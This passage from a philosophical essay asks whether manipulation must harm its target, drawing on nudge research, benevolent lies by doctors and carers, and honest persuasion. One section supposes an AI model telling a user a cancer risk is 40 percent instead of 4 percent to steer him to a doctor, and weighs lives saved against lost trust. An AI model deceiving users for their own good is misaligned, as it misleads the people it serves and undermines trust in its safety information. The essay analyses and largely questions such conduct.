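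People who have just encountered a nudge are less suspicious. *Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024) reports three experiments with 2,083 participants. One group saw a form with the option that helps other people already selected, another had to opt in to it, and a third had to make an active choice. Those with the preselected option chose it more often, but they did not report less autonomy or less satisfaction with their choice. They did feel a slightly greater threat to their freedom when real money was involved. The researchers concluded that default nudges are less manipulative than critics sometimes fear.

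The results don't fully support that conclusion. People saying they felt free is weak evidence that nobody manipulated them, because skilful manipulation often leaves its target feeling free. These nudges also promoted choices that help others, so the participants were not judging an influence intended for their own benefit.

Surveys on food come closer to the right kind of case, but they measure whether people accept a nudge, not whether they consider it manipulative. *Are You "Nudgeable"?* reports that between 57 and 71 percent of a representative British sample accepted nudges towards healthy eating, depending on the type of nudge. People can accept a nudge and still think that it manipulates people for a good cause. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, a study of shoppers, telling people that a grocery cart came already packed substantially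 affected whether they accepted it. People seem to care about openness even when they approve of the aim.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls for more research on how people distinguish manipulation from other influence. Researchers could describe the surgeon's choice of words, vary only whether the patient survives, and ask participants whether he manipulated her. If participants gave the same answer in both versions, the harm criterion would have little support in ordinary usage.

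### Whether the targets gain

Manipulative nudges can help people only if nudges change what people do. *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis of more than 200 publications by Mertens and colleagues (2022), found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is conventionally moderate. But journals are more likely to publish an experiment if the nudge worked. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this publication bias but judged it too mild to explain their result. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a different correction for the bias and estimated an average effect of 0.04, close to zero.

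A newer analysis pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It also found a small positive effect, which became statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias (Stehlík, 2025, *Signal vs. Noise*).

Government trials avoid the problem of selective publication if researchers can see all of them. Two American "nudge units" had run 165 trials by July 2019, testing 347 nudges on almost 37 million people, and they gave researchers the results of every trial. In the randomised trials, nudges increased the behaviour they promoted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Bruns and colleagues also note that nudges seem to have smaller effects in real policies than in the laboratory.

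These averages matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to rely on nudges, but much less to the argument. Frederik Anseel, quoted by UNSW BusinessThink, objects that such analyses combine very different nudges into one number. Some nudges can have large effects even when the average is near zero. In one pension plan that Lichtenberg mentions, the share of employees saving for retirement rose from 49 to 86 percent when the employer began to enrol them automatically. Even an effect of 1.4 percentage points means that, out of a million people, at least 14,000 did something they would not have done otherwise.

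It is harder to show that any of them gained. Cheung and colleagues found a large increase in fruit sales, but they compared single weeks at a single stall, and the stall's total sales were also about 40 percent higher in the week of the nudge. In the four weeks after the fruit went back behind the counter, the stall sold 101, 140, 122 and 90 pieces, so the best of those weeks came close to the week with the nudge. The study also didn't track what customers did with the fruit. A nurse who bought an apple may have eaten it instead of a biscuit, eaten it as well as one, or not eaten it at all.

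Pensions are more promising, because most people need money in old age, but some people lose by saving. Suppose a default puts $1,000 of a woman's pay into a fund that earns 5 percent a year, when she would otherwise have used it to pay off a $1,000 credit card debt at 20 percent. After a year she has earned $50 and paid $200 in interest, so the default has cost her $150 (ignoring taxes and any employer contribution).

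To show that a nudge helped its targets, researchers would need a comparison group without the nudge and a measure of how people's lives went, such as net wealth or years of life. They would also have to wait long enough to see whether people undid the benefit in other parts of their lives. They would not need to identify who gained, because if people with the nudge did better on average than they would have done without it, at least one of them gained.

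Lichtenberg mentions an experiment in Ethiopia that meets most of these conditions. Researchers showed some villagers true documentaries about people in nearby areas who had escaped poverty, and showed others an entertainment video. Six months later, those who saw the documentaries had higher aspirations, saved a little more and invested more in their children's education. But like many of the nudges that most clearly help people, the documentaries are hard to see as manipulation, even though the researchers picked encouraging stories and left out depressing ones.

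In the end-of-life experiment, more than 75 percent of responses favoured comfort as an overall goal, whichever default people had. The defaults changed only their choices about particular treatments. A default that favours comfort therefore brings most people's answers closer to what they say they want, and can do so without their noticing. The choices were hypothetical, and someone might prefer comfort in general and still want dialysis without contradicting themselves. But if a hospital quietly used such a default with real patients, some would probably avoid treatment they did not want.

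Schramme (2023), in *Why Health-enhancing Nudges Fail*, doubts that nudges improve health at all. If health includes everything about how a person functions and lives, an outsider cannot know which choices will improve it, and the nudges themselves may be bad for her. This objection is fair in the fruit example, since a worried dieter may be better off with the cake. It has little force in the surgeon example, because Schramme is concerned with nudges that go beyond directly preventing disease, and the woman is clearly better off alive on any theory of health.

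### The trouble with organ donation

Carroll and colleagues suggest that paternalistic nudges might be "beneficial manipulations", and give organ donor forms as an example. Registrations are much higher when people have to opt out, but they mistakenly write that making the default opt-in greatly increases registrations. Lichtenberg gives consent rates of more than 99 percent in Austria, France, Hungary, Poland and Portugal, which presumed consent. In countries where people had to opt in, the rates ranged from 4.25 percent in Denmark to 27.5 percent in the Netherlands.

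Even when stated correctly, the organ donor default is a poor example of beneficial manipulation, because its target is the person filling in the form, while the benefit goes to the patients who receive her organs. She may enjoy knowing that she is registered, but not if she never noticed the default. For the same reason, Lichtenberg does not count donor defaults as paternalistic.

The argument doesn't strictly need a benefit, since a manipulative nudge that left its target exactly as well off as before would also show that manipulation need not harm. But donor defaults are not clearly harmless. If a man objects to donation on religious grounds and misses the box, the default defeats an important wish of his, and whether that harms him once he is dead is a separate philosophical problem. It is also unclear that the default manipulates most people. In an online experiment that Lichtenberg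 cites, 42 percent of participants agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, and 82 percent stayed on as donors when they had to opt out. The opt-out figure is close to the 79 percent who agreed when they had to choose one way or the other.

### How many nudges have to qualify

A single manipulative nudge that does no harm is enough to refute the harm criterion. The criterion can therefore be false even if defenders are right that nudges such as cafeteria layouts, calorie labels and pension plans aren't manipulative.

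Suppose the surgeon expects his patient to refuse the operation if she thinks about the risk of dying. He talks only about the people who survive, and when she starts to ask about the others, he shows her a photograph of a grateful patient with his grandchildren. She signs the form and lives for another twenty years. Most people would probably say that he manipulated her. The operation's expected benefit outweighed its risk from the start, so the case counts against a definition that requires expected harm as well as one that requires actual harm. Someone who still thinks manipulation requires harm has to deny that he manipulated her, or say that losing the chance to decide for herself was a harm that outweighed twenty years of life.

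Barnhill's definition still holds, because it also covers influence that is only *typically* against people's interests. Diverting patients' attention from the risks of surgery is probably typically against their interests, even if this patient happened to have a good surgeon.

A less dramatic candidate comes from the Dutch takeaway, where the researchers also labelled a yoghurt shake "Bestselling choice!" while the fruit was by the till. The stall sold only a handful of these shakes a week, far fewer than another of its yoghurts, so the label was apparently false. That makes it much easier to call manipulation than a bowl of apples in a convenient place. The label had no visible effect on sales. But if even one customer believed it, bought a shake instead of a croissant and was slightly healthier as a result, her case is a counterexample, and a clear one because she was lied to.

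## Lies and false impressions meant to help, from doctors to AI assistants

A doctor wants a patient to exercise and get more sleep. She tells him he will almost certainly go blind if he doesn't, though she knows the risk is tiny. He starts walking to work and going to bed at ten, and his health improves. In *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, Stokke uses a similar lie as an example of manipulating a patient for the patient's own good.

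Benevolent deception is giving someone a false belief for their own good. It is a second argument that manipulation need not harm its target, and it avoids much of the dispute about nudges, where people can reasonably disagree about whether apples beside a till exploit a bias. The doctor deliberately gave her patient a false belief to change what he did, which on many accounts is a central case of manipulation. By Noggle's test she acted manipulatively, because she moved his beliefs away from the truth and made him far more afraid than he should have been. Sissela Bok, whom Stokke quotes, writes that people who discover a lie about something important see that the liar manipulated them, since the lie kept them from choosing on the best information available. That applies to the doctor's patient as much as to someone who has lost money to a liar.

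### Whether liars manipulate

In *Manipulation and Deception*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2018) argues that a deceiver gives someone false information to reason from, whereas a manipulator interferes with the reasoning itself. In one of his examples, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly conclude that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Cohen thinks the company manipulated its customers but did not deceive them, because a pill's colour is neither true nor false.

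By this test, the friend who lied to the woman with the lump may not have manipulated her. If her employer had required a check-up, going would have been sensible, so she reasoned well from false information. So did the patient who started going to bed at ten. If benevolent liars deceive people without manipulating them, we can't use their lies to decide whether manipulation has to be harmful.

But the test seems to exclude too much. Suppose a con man forges a letter from a bank, and a careful customer moves her savings to the account named in it. She too reasoned well from false information, but most people would probably say he manipulated her as well as deceived her.

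Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argued that deception and manipulation overlap but neither includes the other. In his best example of a lie without manipulation, a passer-by asks a grumpy man called Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. According to Cohen, manipulators typically pay attention to how their target's mind works and give the target a part in some plan. Smith does neither, since he only wants the stranger to go away.

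This argument is persuasive, though Cohen does not consider it decisive. But the friend of the woman with the lump is not much like Smith. He knew that she would ignore a worry about her health but would not ignore her employer, and he chose his lie accordingly. He paid close attention to her and had a plan for her. So he probably did manipulate her, judging by the features Cohen described in 2023, even if he did not by the 2018 test.

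Another of Stokke's examples keeps the benefit roughly the same and changes only the method. A father pays his teenage son $50 for every random drug test he passes, and the son knows about the arrangement and accepts it. In a second version, the father falsely tells him that the son's grandmother has promised the money. Stokke expects many people to say that the father manipulates his son in the second version. Suppose we add that the father secretly pays the $50 himself. The son then gets the same money and stays off drugs in both versions, so the lie must make the difference.

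Some benevolent lies don't deceive anyone. Stokke imagines an employee, Alan, who asks his boss for a cigarette break. The boss thinks Alan would be better off not smoking, so he says there is no time, although both know there is plenty. The lie is for Alan's own good, but Alan doesn't believe it. This looks more like an order than manipulation, so the argument needs lies that people believe.

Deception meant to help does not have to involve lies. Cohen points out that someone can mislead a patient using only true statements, for example by giving him so much detail that he misunderstands it. Suppose a nervous patient needs a drug to prevent a stroke. The drug causes serious bleeding in one patient in 5,000, and his doctor mentions this in the middle of a list of 40 trivial side effects, all in the same flat voice. He leaves with the impression that the drug has no serious risks, takes it,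 and never has the stroke.

Everything the doctor told him was true, but she arranged it so that he would not notice what mattered. She manipulated him even by the strict 2018 test, and she also did him a great deal of good. Someone who accepts Cohen's distinction may reject the friend's lie as a counterexample to the harm criterion, but would have to accept the doctor's list as one.

Cohen gives an example of what he considers benevolent manipulation. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she thinks of her neighbour Isaac, a proud carpenter who has felt worthless since his stroke. She asks him to make it, and he is delighted. Isaac thinks she came for help and doesn't know that she meant to help him. This is a weaker example, because she did need a shelf and Isaac could make one. Many people would call her request tactful.

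### Lies that comfort

The police tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although he died slowly and in pain. Stokke thinks it natural to say that they deceived her, but is less sure that they manipulated her. He has the same doubt about a doctor who makes a patient's illness sound less serious because the truth would probably depress her.

These lies may not count as manipulation because they are not meant to make anyone *do* anything. The police manipulated the widow if deliberately causing a false belief is enough for manipulation, but not if manipulation has to steer someone's choices. Lies like the one about blindness are better counterexamples to the harm criterion because they avoid this disagreement.

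It is hard to hide a prognosis without affecting the patient's choices, though. Say a woman has six months to live and her doctor tells her she has several years. She enjoys her summer, but puts off visiting her sister in Australia until spring. The doctor only wants to comfort her, but because of his lie she misses the visit. If he told her the same lie to get her to agree to another round of chemotherapy, he would be manipulating her on almost any account.

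It is hard to say whether patients gain when doctors hide a fatal diagnosis from them. Most American doctors did this around 1960, but by the late 1970s almost all of them disclosed such diagnoses. Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* draws on an essay by Bok for three traditional reasons to hide the truth: patients could not understand it, they do not want to know it, and it may harm them by destroying their hope. The first is a poor reason for lying, since a doctor can explain an illness simply without saying anything false. The other two concern the patient's good, but whether they apply depends on the patient. A doctor can often find out whether a patient wants to know by asking her.

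*Hope and Deception* gives reasons on both sides. Hope can help a patient lead the life she has chosen, even if it rests on a deception. But doctors must also consider that a false hope can harm her whether she loses it or not. The woman who put off her trip was harmed by a false hope she never lost, and she may have died without knowing why her doctor had been so cheerful.

People also disagree about what counts as a bad result. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard tells a true story about a doctor who told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself. The doctor took his death as proof that the truth had harmed him, and she decided not to tell patients the truth about such things again. Korsgaard replies that he may have had good reasons to prefer a quick death to a lingering one, though he may also have acted in a moment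 of insane despair. If manipulation required harm by definition, we would have to settle whether the truth harmed him before we could say whether a lie would have been manipulation.

The benefit is easier to see in dementia care. A man with advanced dementia asks every afternoon when his wife will be home, though she died four years ago. If his carer tells him the truth, he grieves as if hearing it for the first time, and by the next day he has forgotten it. So she tells him that his wife is at the shops, and he is almost certainly better off. This counts as deception even though he already believed his wife was alive, because a common definition, which Cohen quotes from the philosopher Thomas Carson, includes causing someone to keep believing something false.

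If the carer only wants to comfort him, this is no clearer a case of manipulation than the lie to the widow. But carers also have to get people washed, fed and into bed. If she tells him that his wife will be home soon and would like him to have had a bath, she is using his false belief to get him to bathe. He does so without a struggle and suffers no obvious harm. This still seems to be manipulation, even if we think she did exactly the right thing.

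A placebo is unusual because the false belief can itself be the treatment. Suppose a doctor tells a man with back pain that a sugar pill is a strong painkiller, and his back hurts less after he takes it. Parents tell similar lies. Millum (2024), in *Lying To Our Children*, describes a mother, Amy Kind, who sprays her five-year-old's bedroom with air freshener every night and calls it "Bad Dream Spray", and it works. But Millum argues that parents are justified in lying to their children less often than most people think.

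Cohen cites growing evidence that placebos can work even when doctors tell patients what they are. The lie therefore did the man no good if his doctor would otherwise have given him an honestly described sugar pill that relieved his pain just as well, but it helped him if she would otherwise have sent him home with nothing. The lie did not make his back worse in either case, so it still counts against the claim that manipulation must do harm.

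### Why helpful lies still seem wrong

In *Autonomy and benevolent lies*, an essay from 1984, the philosopher Thomas Hill (2012) asks why some lies seem objectionable even when the liar breaks no promise and neither intends nor expects any harm. Such lies are hard to criticise on the usual grounds, which are that a lie hurts people, breaks a promise, violates a professional duty or damages trust when someone discovers it.

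According to *A Time to Lie* (2011), Hill thinks benevolent lies fail to respect people's autonomy, because respecting someone's autonomy involves giving her a realistic picture of her situation, however bleak. So on his view we should tell her the truth, especially if she asks for it directly, even when we know it will cause her more pain.

Stokke quotes Hill's fuller account of the right involved, which is people's right to make their own decisions about matters that deeply affect their lives, without certain kinds of interference. These include manipulation and distorting someone's view of her options. Others may still interfere to prevent "a major disaster" or the violation of a more important right.

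Hill gives the example of a woman who thinks her roommate should not get back together with an ex-boyfriend, so she hides information that would have led her roommate to call him. Hill says the woman manipulates her roommate's decision, and that she could justify this only if the reunion would have been a disaster.

Hill reaches these two conclusions separately. He calls it manipulation because of what she did, without asking whether the ex-boyfriend was really so bad. The harm she prevented matters only to whether she was right to do it. If the ex-boyfriend had been violent, Hill could say that she manipulated her roommate and was justified in doing so. Someone who makes harm part of the definition of manipulation would have to say that she didn't manipulate her roommate.

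Philosophers disagree about when a paternalistic lie is justified. In another example Stokke discusses, a husband fears that his wife may attempt suicide and tells her, falsely, that there are no sleeping pills in the house. Absolutists such as Augustine and Kant, who think lying is never justified, would condemn even this lie. Hill could allow it as a way of preventing a disaster. Philosophers who believe in a pro tanto duty not to lie would weigh that duty against the wife's life, and most would probably approve. An act consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, would approve unless the husband had a better option, such as throwing the pills away.

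These views differ more about ordinary cases, where the lie prevents unhappiness or a poor decision. Korsgaard suggests that a consequentialist would most likely say such lies are usually wrong because people are generally the best judges of what is good for them. But when someone is a poor judge of her own good, this explanation gives no reason not to lie to her. It also doesn't explain why people feel guilty after a lie they think was justified. And if there are facts about what makes a life good, Korsgaard argues, there should be experts on those facts, who could lie to the rest of us quite freely.

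Consequentialists have another explanation of why lying is wrong, which doesn't depend on who knows best. As Stokke notes, John Stuart Mill thought that lying makes the liar less honest and weakens people's trust in one another. This is a good argument against a habit of lying, but a weaker one against the carer's lie, because her patient will have forgotten by the next day what she told him.

Korsgaard sets out a Kantian alternative, in which a person has a right to run her own life because it is hers, whether or not she runs it well. She compares lying to stealing someone's voter registration card and voting in that person's place. The thief wrongs his victim even if he votes for the candidate she would have chosen. In the same way, a liar wrongs someone by making a decision that was hers to make, even if he decides as she would have.

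On this view, lies and force are wrong for the same reason, and a paternalistic lie is justified only where paternalistic force would be. The view allows lying to people who cannot use their reason, which probably includes the man with dementia, and telling children lies to encourage them. It rules out lying to a competent adult who is merely upset or about to make a mistake.

This rule is very strict and may go too far. The friend of the woman with the lump had no right to drag her to the clinic, so under the rule he had no right to lie to her either. But many people who would forgive his lie would be appalled if he had dragged her there, which suggests that they don't regard lies and force as equally bad. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against Korsgaard, that some lies to competent people respect their autonomy. A possible example is a man giving up smoking who asks his wife to tell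 him, whenever he weakens, that there are no cigarettes in the house. When she lies to him, she is doing what he decided she should do.

These philosophers can all call a statement a lie without knowing what resulted from it. The word "manipulation" seems to work the same way. If it required a bad result, as "injury" does, people who learned that the doctor's patient was now healthier should take back the claim that the doctor manipulated him. They seem more likely to say that she did manipulate him and that it was worth it.

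### When an assistant exaggerates

Software can also deceive people for their own good. A banking app, for example, might finish a security check in a tenth of a second but show a turning padlock for three seconds, because customers worry when the check seems too quick. They are misled about how long the check took, but they are justified in believing that their money is safe. Like the lie to the widow, this mostly comforts people. An AI assistant can do much more to change people's decisions, because it can give each person a different reason.

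Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he has had blood in his stool for a month and doesn't want to bother a doctor. Assume that 4 percent of people with his symptoms have bowel cancer. The assistant calculates that he would ignore a 4 percent risk, so it tells him the risk is 40 percent. He makes an appointment, the doctor finds a tumour early, and he survives.

Suppose that 1,000 people with the same symptoms get the same answer, and that 40 of them have cancer. If they had heard the true figure, 250 would have seen a doctor, including 10 of the 40. After hearing the false one, 750 go, including 30 of the 40. If early treatment saves half of the additional 20 patients, the exaggeration saves ten lives. It also leads 480 more people without cancer to see a doctor, and it frightens many others who stay at home.

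If manipulation requires actual harm, the assistant manipulated hundreds of users without cancer but not the ten people whose lives it saved, although they all read the same false sentence. If it requires expected harm, the assistant probably manipulated nobody, since the sentence frightened each user but raised their chance of survival by 1 percentage point. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the assistant misled a thousand people to get them to do what it had calculated they should.

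Other definitions fit the case better. Under Barnhill's definition, the assistant probably manipulated everyone who believed it, since false beliefs about one's own health are typically bad for people. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, it did so if training had rewarded it for getting people to seek care. Cohen's 2018 test would count a plainly stated false figure as deception but not manipulation. If the assistant had instead given the true figure and told the man to picture his children at his funeral, it might have manipulated him without deceiving him.

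The case for the exaggeration is weaker if we compare it with a better honest answer. The assistant could give the true risk, explain that treatment is much more likely to work if doctors find the cancer early, and describe what happens at the appointment. If that persuaded 400 people to go, including 16 of the 40 with cancer, the exaggeration would save seven more lives than this answer, instead of ten more.

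Seven lives are still a great deal. But Mill's point about trust matters more for an assistant than for a single doctor, because an assistant's many users can compare its answers. Once they learn that it multiplies risks by ten, they will divide its figures by ten. A woman who is correctly told that her risk is 40 percent will then take it to be 4 percent and stay at home. This argument appeals to the harm done by a general practice of exaggerating, so it gives us no reason to say that the man whose life the assistant saved was not manipulated.

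OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. This rule does not depend on harm, and it makes no exception for manipulation that helps people. OpenAI's stated reason is that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI behaves. A separate commitment covers weapons, violence and other severe harms.

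The rule may not cover the man with the symptoms, however, because it is about what people may use the models for, and the words "targeted or scaled" suggest campaigns more than a single conversation. His case is closer to another commitment, that people using OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". A risk figure ten times too high is not trustworthy, even if it saves the reader's life.

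OpenAI also aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe, and to give them the information they need to make informed decisions. These aims are close to Hill's reasons for telling people the truth. But the company lists minimising harm as a general principle too, which someone could use to defend the exaggeration. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

An assistant can face a problem like the carer's when a user already believes something false. For example, a woman writes that her lump can't be cancer because it doesn't hurt, and asks which cream to put on it. If the assistant only recommends a cream, it says nothing false, but it leaves her with a comforting and dangerous belief. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

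An assistant has less excuse than a carer for going along with the mistake. Korsgaard's exception is for people who cannot use their own reason. An assistant that has read four messages from a stranger usually doesn't know whether the exception applies, whereas a carer who has looked after a man for three years does.

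## Honest persuasion that leaves people worse off

Honest persuasion can leave people worse off, just as manipulation can do them good. The argument from such cases is short:

1. Accurate, well-reasoned persuasion that doesn't mislead its target is not manipulation.
2. It sometimes leaves its target worse off.
3. So leaving someone worse off is not enough to make an influence manipulation.

Harmful honest persuasion bears on whether harm is sufficient for manipulation, while helpful nudges and benevolent lies tested whether it is necessary. It is easy to show that honest persuasion sometimes harms people. Some examples count only against the view that actual harm is sufficient, while others also count against the view that expected harm is. The claim that honest persuasion is never manipulation is more controversial, because some philosophers think people can manipulate others using only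 good reasons.

### Bad luck and missing information

Suppose a treatment has a 90 percent chance of improving a patient's health by 10 points on some scale and a 10 percent chance of making it 30 points worse. If she refuses, her health stays the same. The expected change from treatment is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 points, so the treatment is a good bet. Her doctor gives her these figures, answers her questions and recommends it. She accepts and ends up 30 points worse off.

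The doctor and his patient were unlucky, but he didn't manipulate her. If actual harm were sufficient for manipulation, he would have manipulated her. He would also have manipulated about 100 of every 1,000 patients he advised in the same words, without being able to tell which ones. The case doesn't refute the view that *expected* harm is sufficient, because the advice was likely to help her.

Sound advice can also lead to harm when nobody knows an important fact. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is rationally persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing whether the child is allergic to an ingredient.

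In this example, the person persuaded is an adult but the person at risk is a child, so it doesn't strictly show harm to the target. It is easy to adapt, though. Suppose a dietitian advises a man with high cholesterol to eat a handful of walnuts every morning and explains the evidence accurately. Neither knows he has developed a walnut allergy. He follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

Whether the man's case refutes the expected-harm view depends on whose information we use to set the probabilities. Given what he and the dietitian knew, the walnuts were a good idea. An ideal reasoner who knew all the relevant facts would have judged them almost certain to hurt him. If we use the ideal reasoner's probabilities, the advice carried severe expected harm, yet the dietitian plainly didn't manipulate him.

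A defender might instead use the information that the persuader had or should have had. But if the dietitian should have asked about allergies and forgot, she was careless, which doesn't make her manipulative.

### Painful truths

In Stokke's example, the police lie to a widow about how her husband died. Suppose she asks and they instead tell her the truth, that he lay in the wreck for an hour, conscious and in pain. She has nightmares for years, and she can do nothing useful with the knowledge. The officers could see this was likely. Unless knowing the truth is valuable enough in itself to make up for the nightmares, they did her expected harm as well as actual harm, but few people would say they manipulated her.

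Telling patients about a side effect can help bring it on. This is an example of the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom produces it or makes it worse. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) describes a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain. Some patients signed consent forms that mentioned stomach and bowel side effects. Such symptoms, and decisions to stop treatment, increased six times as much among these patients as among the others. The researchers made this comparison in retrospect, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

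Colloca also describes a trial of atorvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol, with 10,180 patients. For the first five years, neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug and who was on a placebo, and patients taking the drug reported no more muscle complaints than the others. Patients taking the drug reported more only in a later phase, when everyone knew who was taking it. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random in that phase, and knowing that you are taking a statin is different from hearing an honest warning about it. Church, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, cite an estimate that up to 78 percent of the muscle symptoms statin patients report may come from the nocebo effect.

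*Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 130 laboratory experiments that found an average nocebo effect of 0.52 standard deviations, conventionally a medium one. That average doesn't measure how much harm the truth does, because experimenters can produce the effect by saying something false. In one experiment that Colloca describes, researchers told volunteers to expect a very painful shock and then gave them one they could barely detect.

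Studies of warnings about side effects in real treatment have mixed results. Church and colleagues reviewed 13 experiments on people with long-term conditions. In one, which followed 120 men starting silodosin, a drug for an enlarged prostate, those told about its sexual side effects reported one of them more often. In another, which followed 152 people having acupuncture for back pain, a more intense briefing about side effects raised reports of them by 31 percent, but this could have been due to chance. In a study of 116 psychiatric outpatients, by contrast, the uninformed patients reported more side effects and were more likely to stop their medication.

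Holzhüter and Hamann (2020), in *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, gave 51 psychiatric inpatients a placebo instead of their sleeping pills and told them it was a placebo. Those who also received thorough information about side effects did not feel significantly worse than the rest, though such a small trial could easily have missed a difference.

Truthful warnings therefore seem to harm some patients and help others. A doctor usually has good reasons to give them anyway, since the patient may prefer another drug or need to recognise a dangerous symptom. But suppose a woman has decided to take a drug whatever its side effects, and its only side effect is mild nausea, which she can't prevent. Among patients like her, 5 percent feel sick without a warning and 15 percent feel sick with one. She asks about side effects, and her doctor answers truthfully.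 His answer raises her risk of nausea by 10 percentage points and gives her nothing she can use, but he hasn't manipulated her. Although the harm is small, her case counts against the view that expected harm is sufficient for manipulation.

### Chosen sacrifices

People also accept losses knowingly. Suppose a man makes an accurate case to his friend for donating a kidney to a stranger. He tells her about the operation, the weeks off work and the small risk of dying, and argues that the stranger will probably gain many years of life. She thinks about it for six months and donates. She is glad she did, although she has lost a month's wages and now has only one kidney. He didn't manipulate her, even though donating left her worse off and they both knew beforehand that it probably would.

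A defender of the harm criterion could again reply that she isn't worse off, because she achieved one of her goals. But people seem able to sacrifice some of their own good for someone else's.

The defender could also say that a loss isn't a harm if someone accepts it freely and with accurate information. On this view the kidney donor wasn't harmed, but we can tell that only by checking how she came to accept the loss. If her friend had invented the dying stranger, she would have accepted the same loss because of a lie. The lie would explain why his act counts as manipulation, and the harm would add nothing.

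Giving to charity is a more common sacrifice, and AI systems are good at encouraging it. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some exchanged messages with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, typically for about ten minutes. Others talked to professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and a third group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic.

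Compared with the neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by between 6 and 7 pence. Claude increased it by 17 pence in the June version of the paper and 21 pence in a later version. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

This may have been honest persuasion that left people slightly poorer. Claude was instructed to share concrete facts about what donations achieve, but that doesn't guarantee its facts were true. Hackenburg and colleagues report that accuracy varied widely across the AI models in their experiments, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so it is unclear how accurate Claude's appeals for the charity were. The UK AI Security Institute found that prompting models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27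 percent more persuasive than a basic prompt did, but also less accurate.

It is also unclear whether the facts persuaded people. Participants rated Claude above the fundraisers on all seven persuasive techniques in the study, including emotional appeals and gradually escalating commitments, although its instructions mentioned only one of them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that information about an issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the techniques. The approaches from which people said they learned most did not win more signatures.

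The donation experiment can't show that honest persuasion made anyone poorer, but it does show a problem with measuring harm in money. By that measure, Claude harmed its average participant by about 20 pence, and would have done so even if everything it wrote was true and people gave for good reasons.

### Facts that mislead

Whether honest persuasion can be manipulation depends partly on what counts as honest. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone true stories about plane crashes. Suppose the speaker describes five real crashes from the past year and leaves out the tens of millions of flights that landed safely. His listener drives 900 miles instead of flying, which is more dangerous, and has an accident. His true statements misled her, so this isn't honest persuasion, and it would have been just as manipulative if she had arrived safely.

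Omissions are harder to judge when the persuader believes what he is arguing for. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob and supports a strong pro-choice position. She knows some true facts about the development of the fetus that would probably make him wary of her view. She thinks they would lead him into error, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and sets out five conditions for it:

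- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something.
- She believes that it is true and that the evidence justifies it.
- She knows a true fact that he might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves that fact out because it might mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

Harm isn't one of the conditions, and Bob may lose nothing by agreeing with her. Under these conditions, the financial adviser whose client lost a fifth of her savings could have manipulated her without saying anything false, if he had avoided mentioning the fund's worst years in case they put her off. But he explained the risks, so he doesn't meet the conditions.

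He didn't have to tell her everything, though. Breakey accepts that someone who is short of time may concentrate on what she considers the strongest points. People also expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, which makes it harder to accuse them of manipulation for doing so. The excuse about time weakens as a conversation gets longer, and it is weaker still for an AI system, which can quickly write enough to mention the other side. In one of the experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

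A persuader can also mislead people by choosing who hears which argument. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that this can happen even with purely rational persuasion. For example, a candidate might send farmers a sound argument for cutting fuel tax and city-dwellers a sound argument for running more buses. Each group may wrongly conclude that its own concern is her main priority.

Real conversations often mix honest and manipulative methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who tells a client about the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames him about his body. If the client then exercises so much that he injures his knee, we can't tell from the injury which method persuaded him.

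### Manipulators who give good reasons

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin argues against the common view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's ability to reason. In one of his cases, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James has told no lies and exploited no bias, but Gorin treats him as a manipulator.

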